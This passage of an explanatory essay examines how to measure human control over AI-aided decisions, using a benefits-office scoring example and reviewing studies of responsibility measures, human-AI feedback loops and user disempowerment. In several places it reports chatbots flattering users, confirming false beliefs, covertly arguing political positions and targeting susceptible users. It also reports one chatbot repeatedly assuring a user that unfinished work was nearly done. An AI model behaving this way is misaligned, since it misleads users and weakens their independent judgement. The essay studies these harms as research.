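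Here p(x) is the probability of result x, and the sum covers every possible result. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, because you learn nothing by looking at it. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, you learn 0.15 bits from heads and 3.32 bits from tails, so its entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits.

The person's share is then

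Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the final action. Y₁ to Yₘ are the data the automated system collects, Yₐ is its analysis, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given", so the numerator is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once we know all the Y variables. The denominator is the total uncertainty about Z. The share is 0 if the Y variables completely determine the final action, and 1 if they don't help to predict it.

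When a person sees a recommendation, Y, and chooses the final action, X, the formula becomes H(X | Y) / H(X). (The numerator equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Two later papers on the model misprint the last term as H(X).)

Suppose the caseworker departs from 10 percent of the model's recommendations to suspend and 10 percent of its recommendations to pay. She suspends 450 of the 500 claims the model recommends suspending and 50 of the 500 it recommends paying. She therefore suspends half of all claims, so her decision has an entropy of 1 bit before we know the recommendation. Once we know it, we can predict her decision nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits. Her share is therefore about 0.47, although she departs from only one recommendation in ten. If she departs from 1 percent, her share is about 0.08.

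The measure counts randomness and mistakes as the caseworker's contribution. If she ignores the model and tosses a coin, she scores the maximum of 1. A caseworker who departs from 10 percent of recommendations by clicking the wrong button gets the same 0.47 as one who does so after careful reading. A caseworker who always does the opposite of the model's recommendation scores 0, because the recommendation still predicts her decision perfectly. For a caseworker who pays every claim on principle, the formula gives zero divided by zero, even though she has overruled the model 500 times.

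Feedback loops cause another problem. Suppose the vendor retrains the model on her decisions until it predicts them all. Her share falls to 0, even though the model learned its recommendations from her decisions.

### Small shares in theory and in the laboratory

Douer and Meyer applied their formula to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final choice to an operator. When the weapon was more than twice as good as the operator at telling them apart, the operator's share fell below 20 percent. When the two were equally good, the operator's share was 40 to 60 percent if both were accurate and 60 to 80 percent if both were poor, since the operator has little reason to rely on a poor classifier.

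The operator's share was the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only veto it, as long as the analysis ignored time. It did depend on whether the operator and the designers agreed about how bad mistakes would be. With a very accurate weapon, the operator's share was under 10 percent if they agreed, but could rise to 40 or 50 percent if they disagreed strongly.

Douer and Meyer conclude that people often have a small share in determining the outcome even when they perform major functions, and that policies that keep a human in the loop can therefore be misleading. They are right to warn against treating the final say as proof of influence. But a small share can still be valuable if it comes from correcting the model's worst mistakes.

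The formula also assumes that patterns of behaviour in the system stay the same from one period to the next. Suppose the caseworker departs from 10 percent of recommendations in her first year and 1 percent in her second. An analyst who pools the two years gets a share of about 0.31, which is wrong for both. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times to see whether it settles, but it may never settle in an office whose vendor keeps retraining the model.

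They also assumed that the operator was perfectly rational and knew how good the weapon was. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments that tested how real people compare. In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors who judged from a rectangle's length whether a product was defective. A decision aid showed a red or green light as a second opinion. Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one, and everyone worked with both a weak aid, right 69 percent of the time, and a strong one, right 87 percent.

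The students' measured shares were mostly near the predictions: 77 percent against a predicted 69, 85 against 87, and 60 against 47. The exception was the group with the hard task and the strong aid, who should have had a share of 12 percent but had 46 because they trusted their own eyes too much. They also did worse than if they had always obeyed the light, so there was no synergy. Using the share as a target would have rewarded them for relying too much on themselves.

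In the second experiment, 30 students with the hard task used two strong aids. One matched their priorities. The other was set to catch so many defects that it also flagged 65 percent of the good products. Students relied much less on the second aid, as the model predicts, and their share rose from 43 percent with the first aid to 85 percent with the second.

Students also rated how much they had contributed. Across the six combinations of task and aid, these ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with their measured shares. The correlation between measured and predicted shares was 0.98, but six averages can rise and fall together even when one prediction is badly wrong. The ratings depended most on how good students thought the aid was. Students learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a caseworker who waits seven months for the result of an appeal may have a much poorer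 sense of her contribution.

### If she had acted differently

Finding out whether a caseworker could have prevented one family's suspension requires a measure for single events, not an average over 1,000 claims. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, gives one. If a different action by one person would have changed the result, that person's degree of responsibility is 1. If N other things would have had to change first, it is 1/(N + 1). When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before any other vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. When the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

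Douer and Meyer call this approach *counterfactual pivotality*. They object that it analyzes a known set of past actions, while a designer needs to know how much people will contribute on average to future events.

The two measures give opposite results for a caseworker who always copies the model. Her share is 0, but her degree of responsibility for any one suspension is 1, because the family would have kept its money if she had decided to pay. If each suspension also needs the team leader's signature, the team leader has a degree of 1 too. The model's recommendation also has a degree of 1, because the caseworker would have copied a recommendation to pay. Since these degrees can add up to more than 1, they can't be shares of a whole.

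Hiding the recommendations from caseworkers on a random sample of claims would give a third kind of evidence. The table compares three caseworkers who make the final decisions.

| Caseworker | Share over all claims | Degree of responsibility for one suspension | Would hiding the recommendations change how she decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the model | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Reads every file and always reaches the model's answer | 0 | 1 | No |
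| Tosses a coin | 1 | 1 | No |

Only the last column separates copying from independent agreement, and only the share separates careful reading from tossing a coin.

Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what she knew beforehand. Suppose she suspends an honest claim that scored 15, believing there was a 90 percent chance of fraud. Based on that belief, her blame for the family's loss is 0.1. But a score of 15 means a one-in-eight chance of fraud, and if she should have known that, her blame is 0.875. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave her intentions and whether she had a better option out of the definition, though both matter for moral judgement.

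People who never see a case can also be pivotal to its outcome. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), considers systems in which the AI decides when it is confident and flags other cases for a person. The paper compares each mistake with what would have happened if people had made all the decisions. If people would have got it right, responsibility falls on the AI and whoever designed the flagging. If people would have made the same mistake, responsibility falls on the person who decided, but only if the AI had flagged the case.

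A program can't be accountable to a family, so in practice its designer would have to be. This is an advantage over measures that consider only the caseworker. But someone has to find out what staff would have decided without the AI, for example by having them decide a random sample of claims on their own.

### Who spoiled the milk

Opposite verdicts also arise in real workplaces. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a study of an Israeli dairy. When an alert reports that one of 30 milk tanks is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor sends the alert while a tank still contains milk.

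Flushing a tank that isn't empty costs 5,040 shekels on average. Climbing up to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750 shekels in lost production. The alerts are right 99.975 percent of the time. Even if the operator suspects the tank still has milk in it, the chance that it is empty is 99.775 percent, so checking would cost about 748 shekels on average and flushing about 11. The best policy is to obey every alert, so the operator's share of responsibility is 0.

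The researchers asked five people at the dairy about a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers gave similar ratings.

Douer and colleagues compare the managers' judgement to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to blame someone's character and overlook the situation. The managers may also have been thinking about pivotality. If the operator hadn't pressed the button, the dairy would have kept the milk, so the operator's degree of responsibility is 1.

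The share of 0 depends on which options the analysts included. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier and said the operator should have called. If the operator had doubts, calling would have been better than obeying, provided the call settled the matter and cost less than 11 shekels. If the model included that option, the best operator would no longer obey every alert, and the share would be above 0.

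### Testing the model, its use and its effects on society

Both measures start from a decision someone has already chosen to study, but an investigator may first need to find out where a system is changing people's lives. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), recommends testing at three layers. Capability tests examine the AI system itself, human-interaction tests examine what happens when people use it, and systemic tests examine its effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

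An evaluator of the benefits office's model might first run old claims through it and count the honest ones it flags. She might then watch caseworkers to see which of its mistakes they catch. Finally, she might compare rent arrears and homelessness in cities with and without the model. A single caseworker would hardly notice one extra wrongful suspension per hundred claims, but in a country with two million claims, that rate would add 20,000 suspensions.

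Testing all three layers helps evaluators avoid inferring control from a test of the software alone, but it doesn't show how responsibility is divided. When Weidinger and colleagues surveyed existing safety evaluations of generative AI in October 2023, most tested capability. Few tested the other two layers, and few at any layer covered harm to people's autonomy.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures should reflect performance in real use, that researchers should keep refining them, and that the field needs institutions to support this work, as aerospace and medicine have. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources. It found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and developers told the researchers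 that such disclosures took low priority unless they helped sales or compliance. The review covered only properties of the models, such as bias and energy use, and left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as lost trust or concentrated authority.

### Do assistants help people decide for themselves?

Newer benchmarks test whether chatbots behave in ways that support *human agency*. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. It uses one language model to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours, and another to score 25 chatbots' replies.

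| Behaviour | The imaginary user's message | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the chatbot to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
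| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Newer models did not always score higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent on social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored 12 to 24 percent. Anthropic's models scored best overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a high overall score can hide a serious weakness.

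The scores also depend on a contestable idea of agency. For example, an experienced user may want an immediate answer rather than a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues accept this and warn developers not to try to maximise the score. In a check with 468 human raters, the AI marker agreed with the average rating more closely than individual raters did, but the raters disagreed a good deal with each other.

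Each of those tests used a single message. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), uses conversations of up to six turns between a simulated user and one of ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. Across 48,540 conversations, models showed the helpful behaviour being tested 68.7 percent of the time and avoided the harmful one 53.1 percent of the time. On agency and purpose, the figures were lower, at 56.0 and 43.9 percent. For example, when a user was weighing up two jobs, one assistant began with a recommendation. Models supported independent reasoning less often, and encouraged dependence more often, with simulated teenagers than with adults.

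The researchers told the simulated users to persist when a model resisted, so these rates don't describe ordinary conversations. Expert reviewers judged that about 71 percent of a sample put significant or extreme pressure on the model. When outside experts checked the AI judge's verdicts, the majority agreed with it in 83.3 percent of cases.

Both benchmarks measure what assistants do, which may differ from what happens to people. A caseworker might copy an assistant's conclusion even after it asks her excellent questions, or she might ignore its pushy recommendation. To detect situational disempowerment, researchers need evidence about the people themselves. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes following users over time to see whether repeated help leaves them more or less able to act alone. Warning signs would include fewer independent attempts and distress when the assistant is unavailable.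 Measuring these changes requires a record of what people could do before they started using the assistant.

### A measure that all the views could accept

No single number would measure control under all six views, but one set of experiments might produce evidence relevant to each. Researchers would have to specify the outcome and the scale, change what different parties do, and check whether the outcome moves in the direction each party intended. This check excludes the coin-tosser, who affects many outcomes but can't steer them, and it tests tracking directly.

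Suppose the office assigns its teams at random to four groups and counts wrongful suspensions for a year. Teams that change nothing average 60. Teams that hide the model's recommendations average 50. Caseworkers in a third group learn that a late payslip is no longer a reason to suspend, and their teams average 55. In the last group, a manager raises the threshold for automatic suspension from a score of 19 to 20, and the average drops to 35. On these invented figures, the manager has far more control over wrongful suspensions than the caseworkers.

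The office would need to repeat the experiment after the vendor retrains the model, and keep some teams without access to the model throughout for comparison. If new instructions to caseworkers prevented five wrongful suspensions in the first year, two in the third and none in the fifth, that decline would be some evidence of gradual disempowerment. Counting suspensions wouldn't be enough, because claimants may care more about how long a mistake lasts. Claimants would need a say in which outcomes the office measures.

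Even perfect experiments may not settle how to divide credit for an outcome. Suppose giving caseworkers explanations for the model's recommendations prevents no wrongful suspensions, because the caseworkers have no time to read the explanations. Giving them more time alone also prevents none, because the errors can't be spotted from the files. Doing both prevents 30. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint gains, would credit 15 to each change. But that split is a convention, and those who think control belongs to the whole work system could credit all 30 to the combination.

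## How far AI changes people's judgement, and people change the AI

A caseworker at the benefits office can protect a northern family from a bad score only if she can still recognise an honest northern claim. If the scores have led her to distrust northern claims, she will agree with the model when it is wrong about honest families, and her agreement will look like an independent judgement.

Defenders of human oversight expect the overseer to notice the model's errors. Philosophers who ask whether a system tracks human reasons need those reasons to originate outside the system. Both views therefore assume that some human judgement is independent of the AI. Those who think the feedback loop controls the outcomes expect less and less of that judgement to survive. The view that owners control the outcomes could hold whether or not independent judgement survives, although an owner has more power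 if its model shapes users' judgement than if it only advises them.

Everyone's judgement is subject to outside influence, including from colleagues, newspapers and employers. The useful questions are how much influence AI adds, how long it lasts, and whether people notice it.

### From people to a network and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a small bias from people into an AI system and then into other people, using experiments with 1,401 participants in total.

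In the first step, 50 people saw sets of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, again evenly split. The network classified 65 percent of them as more sad.

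The network increased the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers, it was 96 percent accurate and had almost no bias. When they switched 3 percent of the correct answers to "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53 percent of them "more sad", it classified every set as more sad. This gives the best score for a system that developers judge on accuracy, because always answering "more sad" matches 53 percent of the random labels, while giving that answer a random 53 percent of the time matches only about 50 percent. People's real answers were right 63 percent of the time, so they fell between the correct answers and the random ones.

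In the last step, 50 new people first did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. They then did 300 more trials, in each of which they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs about a third of the time.

More importantly, people learned the bias and applied it in their first answers, before they saw the network's answer for that set of faces. On average, 56.3 percent of these first answers were "more sad", rising from 51 percent in the first block of trials to 61 percent in the last.

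This makes an obvious safeguard less effective. The benefits office could hide each score until the caseworker had read the file and written down her own view. That would stop her from copying the score, but whatever she had learned from the last thousand scores would still affect her judgement.

### Does it matter that the adviser is an AI?

Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with people in place of the network. A second group of 50 saw the first group's answers and then judged new sets alone. They chose "more sad" 55 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the first group's 53 percent. Two more groups saw answers with false labels, so that one group thought the network's answers came from a person and the other thought people's answers came from an AI system.

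| Whose answers people saw | Whose they thought they were | "More sad", first block to last | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 51% to 61% | 33% |
| Network | Person | 51% to 55% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49% to 55% | 32% |
| People | Person | No detectable rise | 11% |

The label had a large effect on whether people immediately changed their answers. When they thought an AI system disagreed with them, they changed their answers about a third of the time, whether or not the other answer really came from an AI system. Both the label and the source of the answers affected how biased people became. The network's answers were more biased than people's and probably more consistent, which would make the pattern easier to learn.

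Participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment had half a second to judge twelve faces. This gave them much less evidence of their own than a caseworker gets from a whole file, so they may have been unusually willing to learn from the network. The researchers also warn of a snowball effect, but they did not train a second network on the newly biased answers. Their experiment shows that a bias can grow in one round of the loop, but not how far it would grow after ten.

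### Learning without noticing

In another experiment, 120 people watched a hundred moving dots for a second and estimated what share was moving to the right. They worked with three simple programs. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one made random errors of the same average size. Participants gave their estimate before seeing the program's, so they could not copy it.

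People's average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points with the biased program. In a follow-up, it reached 5.0 points among 50 people who worked only with that program. The accurate program cut the average error in people's own judgements from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In a similar follow-up, the improvement was larger, at 3.6 points.

Glickman and Sharot asked participants how much each program had influenced them. Participants said the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them about equally. A caseworker who sincerely says she ignores the score may therefore be wrong.

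People can learn from an accurate program, which complicates the case for keeping their judgement independent. Suppose the office's model is right about most claims but badly wrong about seasonal workers. A caseworker who learns from it may judge claims better in general but become less likely to catch its mistakes about seasonal workers.

A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 percent of the results showed White men. They then showed people six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and asked them to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager. Participants picked the White man 32 percent of the time before seeing the generated images and 38 percent afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28 to 27 percent. The images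 appeared for a second and a half at a time, about as long as people look at a picture on a phone. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether any of these effects last.

### Reversing a bias

If people can learn a bias from AI, they might also be able to unlearn one that way. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on this with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose the character traits that fitted their first impressions. Without recommendations, they tended to choose traits that people associate with the stranger's gender. They then repeated the task with recommendations that the researchers had prepared in advance, but that participants believed came from an AI system analysing the faces.

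Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped. Recommendations that contradicted them reversed the bias, so that participants chose the more "masculine" traits for women and the more "feminine" ones for men. But the contradictory advice had less effect. In the second experiment, with 191 people, participants' choices showed 46 percent of the bias in the stereotyped advice and 29 percent of the bias in the contradictory advice. Participants accepted masculine traits for women readily enough but resisted feminine traits for men.

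The experiment showed people the advice on screen while they chose, so it measures how far they followed the advice rather than what they had learned. Still, if the vendor removed the northern bias from its scores, the office shouldn't assume that caseworkers would adopt the correction as fully as they had adopted the bias.

Contradictory advice was more persuasive when a language model turned the traits into a short description, but explanations can also make people too sure of themselves. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, had 124 people label news articles as left, centre or right, before and after seeing a language model's label and its explanation. People became more confident whether or not the model's label matched the standard rating of the publisher. Those who saw a detailed explanation had about three times the odds of switching their answer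 as those who saw a brief one. (Reasonable people disagree about whether an article is biased, so a switch isn't necessarily a mistake.)

### What happens in conversations with Claude

Laboratory tasks can't show how often AI affects people's judgement in ordinary life. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, used an automated classifier to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

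They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill counts only if she needs it to form accurate beliefs, make her own value judgements or act on her values. For example, someone who uses satellite navigation isn't disempowered by no longer being able to steer by the stars.

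A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so the study mainly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. The table gives the rates that Anthropic published for each form of disempowerment, with an example in which a caseworker asks a chatbot about a colleague she has fallen out with.

| Form of potential | Example | Mild | Severe |
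|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms her unfounded suspicion that he takes bribes | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | It labels him a bad person, and she accepts the label | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | It drafts an accusation, and she sends it unchanged | 1 in 47 | 1 in 6,000 |

The potential for AI to disempower users was concentrated in personal topics. It was moderate or severe in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of use. Users mostly asked the AI to tell them whether they were in the wrong or what to write, and they usually accepted the answer.

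These rates measure the potential for disempowerment, not harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about her own health. The doctor could use that position to disempower the patient, but most doctors use it in the patient's interest.

The study also looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written. It found signs of reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018 percent. Some users said "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. These cases have no comparison group, so it is unclear what users would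 have done without the chatbot. Chatbots distorted reality mostly by agreeing with what users already believed, and someone who left her partner after Claude called him toxic might have left anyway.

The trend over time is also hard to interpret. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people who give ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

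A count like this would not include the benefits office's score, because the score appears on every file without the caseworker requesting it.

### Flattery over three weeks

A *sycophantic* assistant agrees with people whether or not they are right. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. The longest study assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, on topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

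Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask the AI. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. People who used the sycophantic chatbot also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives, 5.51 compared with 5.70 for the neutral one. Both effects are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people differ).

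People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others, were no less intellectually humble, and did not rate themselves more highly against the average person. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more. However, Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a single conversation made people's political views more extreme, or made them less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. Three weeks of flattery therefore had a clearer effect on where people wanted to take their problems than on how well they thought about them. It is not known whether the effects would grow over months.

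### Choosing from someone else's list

An AI writing assistant can influence people even if they reject every suggestion they disagree with. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote with an assistant that suggested ideas from one side of an issue. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they could choose from. The researchers compare this to the way newspapers affect which issues people think are important. They caution that their study was not designed to establish cause and effect. Earlier experiments, however, found that biased autocomplete can change both what people write and the opinions they later report.

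Suppose an assistant helps the caseworker write a case note and suggests five points, all of them reasons for suspicion. She deletes the two that are false and keeps the three that are true. The note is accurate and she agrees with all of it, but she never adds that the claimant phoned twice to explain the late payslip.

### One argument or eight weeks of hints

Chatbots can be very persuasive when used to change someone's mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which British adults discussed a political issue with a language model. The conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI, and 36 to 42 percent of one model's effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour.

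In these experiments, researchers arranged the persuasive conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead let people talk to a chatbot about whatever they liked. They built the chatbot themselves and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had the ordinary version, and some of these finished with one openly persuasive conversation.

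Eight weeks of hints moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The argument also had little effect on people who did encounter it. Velez and colleagues estimate that they moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained discussion. People also rated the stealthy chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

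The result is reassuring about secret political campaigns by chatbot companies, at least those that only change a chatbot's instructions, but less so about the benefits office. On every claim, a caseworker sees a score for the judgement she is about to make, and she can't switch to another vendor if she finds the scores biased. She is more like the people judging faces, who had 300 rounds of answers to learn from. On the other hand, she sees only a number, with no argument to persuade her.

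### How people change the AI

People also influence AI systems. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which replies people will like, then use its predictions to train the chatbot. Users' tastes can therefore affect how the chatbot later influences them.

Users' tastes lean towards agreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try their three chatbots without labels, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Claude's users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

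Approval fell below average where people showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, but stayed above average where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore learn about some messages that people regretted, but would get positive feedback when people came to believe something false.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether this bias reaches the chatbot through a preference model. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to pick the best. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much. Williams and colleagues found a stronger effect when they trained a model directly on simulated users' approval, as the model learned to target susceptible users. Anthropic's preference model is meant to favour honesty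 and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset some of the bias in users' approval. The company also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Users' approval therefore influences the system, but developers control how much influence it has.

People can also influence an AI system on purpose if they know it learns from them. Suppose fifty caseworkers share an office's 750 investigations, each doing ten in the north and five in the south. One of them wants to teach the model not to treat the north as suspect, so she does five in the north and ten in the south. The totals change from 500 and 250 to 495 and 255, and the recorded northern fraud rate falls from twice the southern rate to about 1.94 times. If all fifty split their investigations evenly, the gap would, on average, disappear from the new data.

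Claimants can be worse off when caseworkers use their decisions to teach the model. A caseworker who would normally give a family another week to find a payslip might suspend the claim instead, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore missing payslips. The vendor would also be wrong to treat her decisions as a record of how she normally works. The office could measure this effect by telling a random half of its caseworkers that their decisions will train the next version of the model, and telling the other half, truthfully, that theirs won't. It could then compare how the two groups treat similar claims.

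AI can also distort the written record of people's opinions. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help with writing changes what readers think of the writer and her views. If AI makes a caseworker's tentative note sound certain, and the vendor trains the model on that note, the model will learn from a judgement that sounds more confident than hers was.

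### People who say AI gives them more control

Many heavy users describe feeling empowered by AI. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and July 2025, the researchers collected video diaries and interviewed people for about two hours each in their homes and offices. Google funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

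Participants most often reported that using AI over time had made them better able to shape their own lives. A father in Singapore who had known nothing about autism services could now judge the expertise of the clinicians treating his son. A woman credited AI with helping her speak up at work, and with the respect and higher pay that followed.

These gains mattered more to them than mistakes did. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation and received repeated assurances that it was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, the chatbot failed, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using the chatbot because she believed it had earlier helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult.

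People whose lives were least stable reported the largest gains and were also the most likely to bring emotional problems to a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* found more disempowerment potential among vulnerable users, who may be the same people. A woman with no one else to ask about her boyfriend may get real help from a chatbot and also come to rely on its judgement of him.

Beacock and colleagues caution that these are *perceived* gains, which may not bring new skills or material benefits. Participants also had worries, and one feared he was "getting dumb" when he caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. Hardly anyone felt more able to influence the economy or the government. The study also recruited existing daily users, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on chatbots after finding them useless or harmful.

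The dot experiment is a reason not to rely on people's own reports of how AI has affected them, whether they report harm or benefit. Some of the gains are more than feelings, though. One participant photographed a broken door, learned the name of the part he needed, and fixed it. People can become more capable in this way while their judgement becomes less independent, so evidence of one doesn't refute the other.

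### A study long enough to tell

The experiments described here lasted from a single sitting to eight weeks of treatment, but a caseworker may use scores for ten years. Hiding the scores from some new caseworkers for a year would be a first step. A study that could settle how far caseworkers and the model change each other would randomly assign recruits to three groups for two years. The first group would work without scores, the second would see scores from a model that never changes, and the third would see scores from a model that the vendor retrains on that group's own decisions.

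Every three months, all three groups would judge practice files with no score on the screen, and the researchers would know the true answers. The researchers could find the model's existing errors by investigating a random sample of claims, so they would not need to plant a bias, which would be wrong when real families' rent is at stake. Nobody would see a score for the last six months, which would show whether any difference wears off.

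If the second group came to share the model's errors and the third group's errors grew with each retraining, the loop would be shaping the judgement meant to correct it. If the third group's decisions instead made the model more accurate, people would be steering the model. If both groups were still as good at spotting the model's errors as the recruits who had never seen a score, they would have kept the independent judgement that defenders of oversight rely on.

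The study would need about 1,200 caseworkers to detect effects as small as those of the sycophantic chatbot, around 0.2 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations takes about 16/*d*² people per group, which here means 400 in each of three groups. Testing everyone before they start would reduce the number needed.

To study personal use, researchers could spend several years running a chatbot like the one Velez and colleagues built, randomly varying how readily it agrees with people and paying a comparison group to do without one. They could then compare the groups' skills, friendships, earnings and major decisions. They should also ask people whether they stand by those decisions, although people may, like Bob with his conspiracy theories, approve of a choice because of what the chatbot has taught them to value. To help tell whether that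 had happened, researchers could record what people cared about at the start and compare chatbot users with those who had no chatbot.

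## Whether a person with the final decision improves the result

Having the final decision may give a caseworker influence, but it improves the office's decisions only if they would be worse without her. She can use her independent judgement and still make them worse.

Suppose the model recommends paying or suspending each of 1,000 claims and is right on 900. The caseworker overrules it on 100 claims, correcting 40 wrong recommendations but replacing 60 right ones with wrong decisions. The office ends up with 880 correct decisions. She affected the outcomes, but the office would have made 20 fewer mistakes if it had followed every recommendation.

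If a wrongful suspension is as bad as paying a fraudulent claim, a caseworker improves the results when more than half of her overrides are right. But if a wrongful suspension is three times as bad, overruling a recommendation to suspend is worthwhile as long as she is right more than one time in four. An office therefore can't tell whether its caseworkers help until it has decided how bad each mistake is.

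### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Green and Chen (2019) explain in *Disparate Interactions* that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person doesn't notice that the system has gone wrong. For example, a fraudulent claim scores 2, and the caseworker overlooks a payslip dated two months after the job ended because nothing on her screen prompted her to look. In a *commission error*, a person follows the system despite evidence against it. For example, the caseworker might suspend a claim for a missing payslip that is actually in the file.

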